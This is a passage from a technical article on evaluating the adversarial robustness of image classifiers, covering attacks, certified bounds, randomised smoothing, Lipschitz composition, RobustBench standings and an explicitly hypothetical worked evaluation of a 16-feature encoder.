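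The attacks themselves explain most of this conflict. Unlike FGSM, the scaled gradient moves only the pixel with the largest derivative by the full ε. At the largest budget, the average Euclidean length of the change was 2.63 for FGSM and only 0.64 for the ℓ∞ attack, so the ℓ∞-trained networks had faced a much easier test. When FGSM attacked all the networks, the two measures agreed:

| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM, points | Relative displacement |
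|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ step | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Training with the ℓ∞ step reduced displacement by 28% but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%, so an encoder can become noticeably steadier without making the classifier much more robust.

Displacement depends on which attack altered the images, although Ismalej and colleagues describe geometric measures as a benchmark that works for any architecture or attack. Their main results use a three-dimensional embedding of the features rather than the features the head receives, though they report both. The distance between any two images is a less useful reference than the distance between classes, because many pairs belong to the same class. The networks were small, trained on only 1,000 images and tested only against single-step attacks, so the study is better evidence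 for using the same attacks on every model than for any particular geometric measure.

### Proofs instead of searches

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper one. If C(ε) is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof exists, then

C(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε)

Suppose a verifier certifies 250 of 1,000 images and an attack leaves 400 correctly classified. The true robust accuracy is then between 25% and 40%, because 150 images withstood the attack but were not certified. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper limit on what a more thorough verifier could certify.

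An exact, or complete, verifier finds the smallest lead the correct class can have over each other class in the permitted region. If all these leads are positive, the image is certified. Many networks consist of linear layers and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is linear and easy to check. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, bounds the lead in each, and discards the cases that cannot contain an error.

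De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the running time of exact verification grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. If 20 units could be either on or off, there are about a million patterns, and with 100 units there are about 10³⁰. Bounds let the verifier skip most of them, but exact verification is still practical mainly for networks that are small or trained to be easy to verify.

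Interval bound propagation takes much less computation. It replaces each input value with a range and computes the range that each unit can take, layer by layer. Suppose two inputs can each vary by ε, and a layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Each of these can vary by 2ε, so the computed bounds let a + b vary by 4ε. But a + b equals 2x₁, which can vary by only 2ε. The bounds are too wide because the method allows x₂ to be high in a and low in b. In a deep network, such errors accumulate until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

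Training can keep these ranges narrow, but this usually lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial training preserves more of that accuracy, but verifiers cannot certify most of the resulting networks in a reasonable time. Recent methods combine the two by training a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained one. De Palma trains it to match the other network's features. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train it to match the output probabilities instead and report up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than with features.

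Randomised smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's internals. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If this label has a probability of at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, no ℓ₂ change smaller than

σ · t(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and t(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, t is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. Because p is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%.

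A stochastic encoder does not automatically get this certificate. It adds noise to the features rather than the pixels, and in a VIB encoder the amount of noise varies from image to image, whereas the formula requires the same noise for every image. An evaluator can smooth the whole classifier by adding noise to the pixels, but the proof then applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

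### From the features back to the image

For a classifier with an encoder and a head, a proof can treat the two parts separately. An encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

Now suppose the head gives the same label for every feature vector less than 2 away from z, and L = 20. A change to the image shorter than 0.1 moves z by less than 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the label cannot change. The certified radius for the image is the radius for the head divided by the encoder's constant:

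r = r_F / L = 2 / 20 = 0.1

Rescaling the features multiplies r_F and L by the same factor, so r stays at 0.1.

The head's radius is easy to compute if the head is linear. The distance from z to the boundary between the correct class y and another class j is (s_y − s_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂, so a score difference of 6 and a weight difference of length 3 give a distance of 2. With ten classes, the radius is the smallest of nine such distances.

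The encoder's constant is harder to find. Multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer gives an upper bound. If each of four layers stretches its input by at most a factor of 2.1, the bound is about 19.4. The true value may be much smaller, because the directions one layer stretches most need not be the ones the next layer stretches most. A small certified radius may therefore result from a loose bound rather than a sensitive encoder.

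The certificate in this example falls well short of the usual budgets. Its radius of 0.1 is a fifth of the ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and it covers ℓ∞ changes only up to just under 0.5/255. Covering ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 with the same head would require a radius of 1.74, so the encoder's L could be at most about 1.15.

A small k makes the head much easier to check. With two or three features, an evaluator can map all the regions of even a complicated head. But the encoder still has 3,072 inputs and all its hidden layers, and an exact verifier has to handle the units in those layers whatever k is. The formula for r doesn't contain k either. Barsbey and colleagues derive a similar bound for a two-class model, where an ℓ₂ attack can raise the average loss by at most ε times the encoder's constant times the length of the head's weight vector.

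A shorter feature vector makes some bounds slightly tighter, but it doesn't make the encoder less sensitive. If a verifier can show only that each feature moves by at most 0.5, the bound on the whole vector's movement is 0.5 × √16 = 2 with 16 features and 0.5 × √256 = 8 with 256, even if the true displacement is the same in both encoders.

### Certified classifiers on a shared encoder

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) applies this composition to an encoder that a company runs as an online service. Clients train their own heads on the features the encoder returns. A client cannot certify the whole classifier layer by layer because the encoder's weights are secret. Randomised smoothing works without the weights, but it can require 100,000 requests to the service for a single test image.

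The proposed service also converts a radius in feature space into a radius for the image. The client finds the distance r_F within which its own head is safe and sends this number along with the image. The service tries an input radius r and bounds how far each feature can move, from Lᵢ below its original value (a negative number) to Uᵢ above it. The feature vector can then move by at most

√(the sum over all features of max(Lᵢ², Uᵢ²))

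If this is below r_F, the service tries a larger r, and otherwise a smaller one, until it finds the largest radius it can prove. Each bound applies to one image, so it can be tighter than a constant that has to hold everywhere. The client needs two requests per test image, and smoothing takes the server about 1 second per image instead of about 74, because the client adds the noise to the features itself.

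Qu and colleagues also trained encoders with a penalty on the product of the layers' stretching factors. The table gives the average certified ℓ₂ radius for CIFAR-10 images. All the encoders were trained on a different dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, and then frozen. The self-supervised encoders were trained without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image.

| Encoder training | Direct bounds on the head | Smoothed head |
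|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Self-supervised, adversarial | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Self-supervised, with stretching penalty | 0.138 | 0.171 |
| Supervised | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Supervised, adversarial | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| Supervised, with stretching penalty | 0.174 | 0.172 |

The penalty raised the certified radius at least fourfold compared with adversarial training. This does not show that the adversarially trained encoders were easier to attack, because the bounds may be looser for them. The task and the head also affected the radius. With direct bounds, the self-supervised encoder with the penalty had an average radius of 0.090 on one dataset and 0.258 on another. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

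### The current standard of comparison

RobustBench ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives its standings as Bunzel recorded them in July 2026, in per cent.

| Data and budget | Models | Average clean | Average under attack | Best model, clean | Best model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 93.60 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
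| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The newest model on the list is from 2024. The best model in each row uses MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that makes a network's features sparser after training. AutoAttack isn't designed for this extra step, so the figures could be too high. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. The top model in Pan and colleagues' tests scored slightly lower than the MeanSparse one, so a new CIFAR-10 defence has to compete with about 74% or 75% at 8/255.

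Certified accuracy is much lower than the best accuracy measured under attack. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 44.3% at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.75. Those proofs also hold at a radius of 0.5, so the model's certified accuracy there is at least 44.3%. The best model on RobustBench keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack at that radius, so the gap is at most 43 points.

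Certified accuracy is 12.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0. That radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, because those changes have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The best model under attack at that ℓ∞ budget keeps 75.28% accuracy. The gap of nearly 63 points overstates the difficulty, because a proof designed for ℓ∞ would have fewer changes to cover. For ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists certified accuracies of 45.0% at a radius of 1.0 and 28.0% at 2.0 for a method that combines smoothing with adversarial training. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on 224 × 224 images would require a radius of about 6.1.

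These gaps are between different models, so they do not show how far any one model's attacked accuracy is from its true robust accuracy. Some of the difference comes from loose proofs, and some may come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

### A worked evaluation of a 16-feature encoder

Suppose a research group claims that a stochastic encoder with 16 features makes a CIFAR-10 classifier robust without adversarial training. All the results below are made up.

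The threat model allows changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The attacker knows all the weights and the noise distribution, but not which noise the model will draw next. For each prediction, the model averages the class probabilities over 12 noise draws. Because its predictions still vary, the evaluator classifies each altered image 100 times and counts the attack as successful if more than half the predictions are wrong. By the same rule, the model gets 92% of unaltered images right.

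The evaluator first checks the attack code on a network with known weaknesses, then runs the attacks in this order:

1. AutoAttack on a copy of the model without noise. This is cheap, and the evaluator tests the altered images on the real model. Accuracy falls to 41%.
2. APGD on the real model, with gradients averaged over 20 draws at each step. The evaluator uses cross-entropy, the margin and the targeted DLR, with five restarts each, and keeps doubling the draws and steps until accuracy stops falling. It reaches 24%.
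3. Feature matching, which moves the 16 features towards those of images from each of the other nine classes. The evaluator repeats it on the 512 features that enter the narrow layer. Accuracy falls to 21%.
4. Square Attack on the averaged predictions, with a fixed random seed during the search. Accuracy falls to 20%.

At each stage, an image counts as correct only if the classifier has labeled it correctly under every attack so far. A separate program confirms that all the altered images are within the budget ε. The evaluator also raises ε to half the pixel range, where accuracy should be no higher than 10%, and plots accuracy at smaller budgets in case the encoder helps only at those.

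The controls go through the same attacks. Each figure is a percentage averaged over five training runs, and runs of the same model differ by about two percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trained features, with noise | 92 | 20 |
| 16 trained features, no noise | 92 | 19 |
| 16 features from a random projection, with noise | 91 | 8 |
| 512 features, with noise | 92 | 7 |
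| 512 features, no noise | 93 | 6 |
| Frozen 16-feature encoder with new heads | 92 | 18 |

These results would support the claim that, under these attacks, the trained 16-feature encoder raised accuracy at 8/255 by about 13 points. Noise contributed little, the random projection did not reproduce the gain, and most of the gain remained with the new heads. The results would not justify calling the classifier robust, since it misclassifies at least 80% of the attacked images, while the best models on RobustBench classify about 75% correctly at the same perturbation size. To claim that narrower encoders are more robust in general, the group would also need to find a trend across the other widths.

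Other outcomes would justify different conclusions:

| Outcome | Sentence it would justify |
|---|---|
| All the models fall to 0% | "None of these classifiers is robust at 8/255, and the encoder does not change that." |
| Square Attack lowers accuracy from 21% to 9% | "Robust accuracy is at most 9%, and the gradient-based attacks are unreliable on this model." |
| The 512-feature models also keep 20% | "The classifier resists these attacks on 20% of images, but the narrow layer is not the reason." |
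| The random projection also keeps 20% | "Reducing the features to 16 raised measured robustness, whether or not the layer was trained." |
| Accuracy falls to 7% with new heads | "The measured robustness depends on the original head, so the encoder alone does not explain it." |
| The gain disappears when the noise is removed | "The gain depends on the noise, and a better attack on the noisy model might remove it." |

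If a verifier also certified 5% of the images for the version without noise, the evaluator could say that this version's robust accuracy on the test set is between 5% and 19%.
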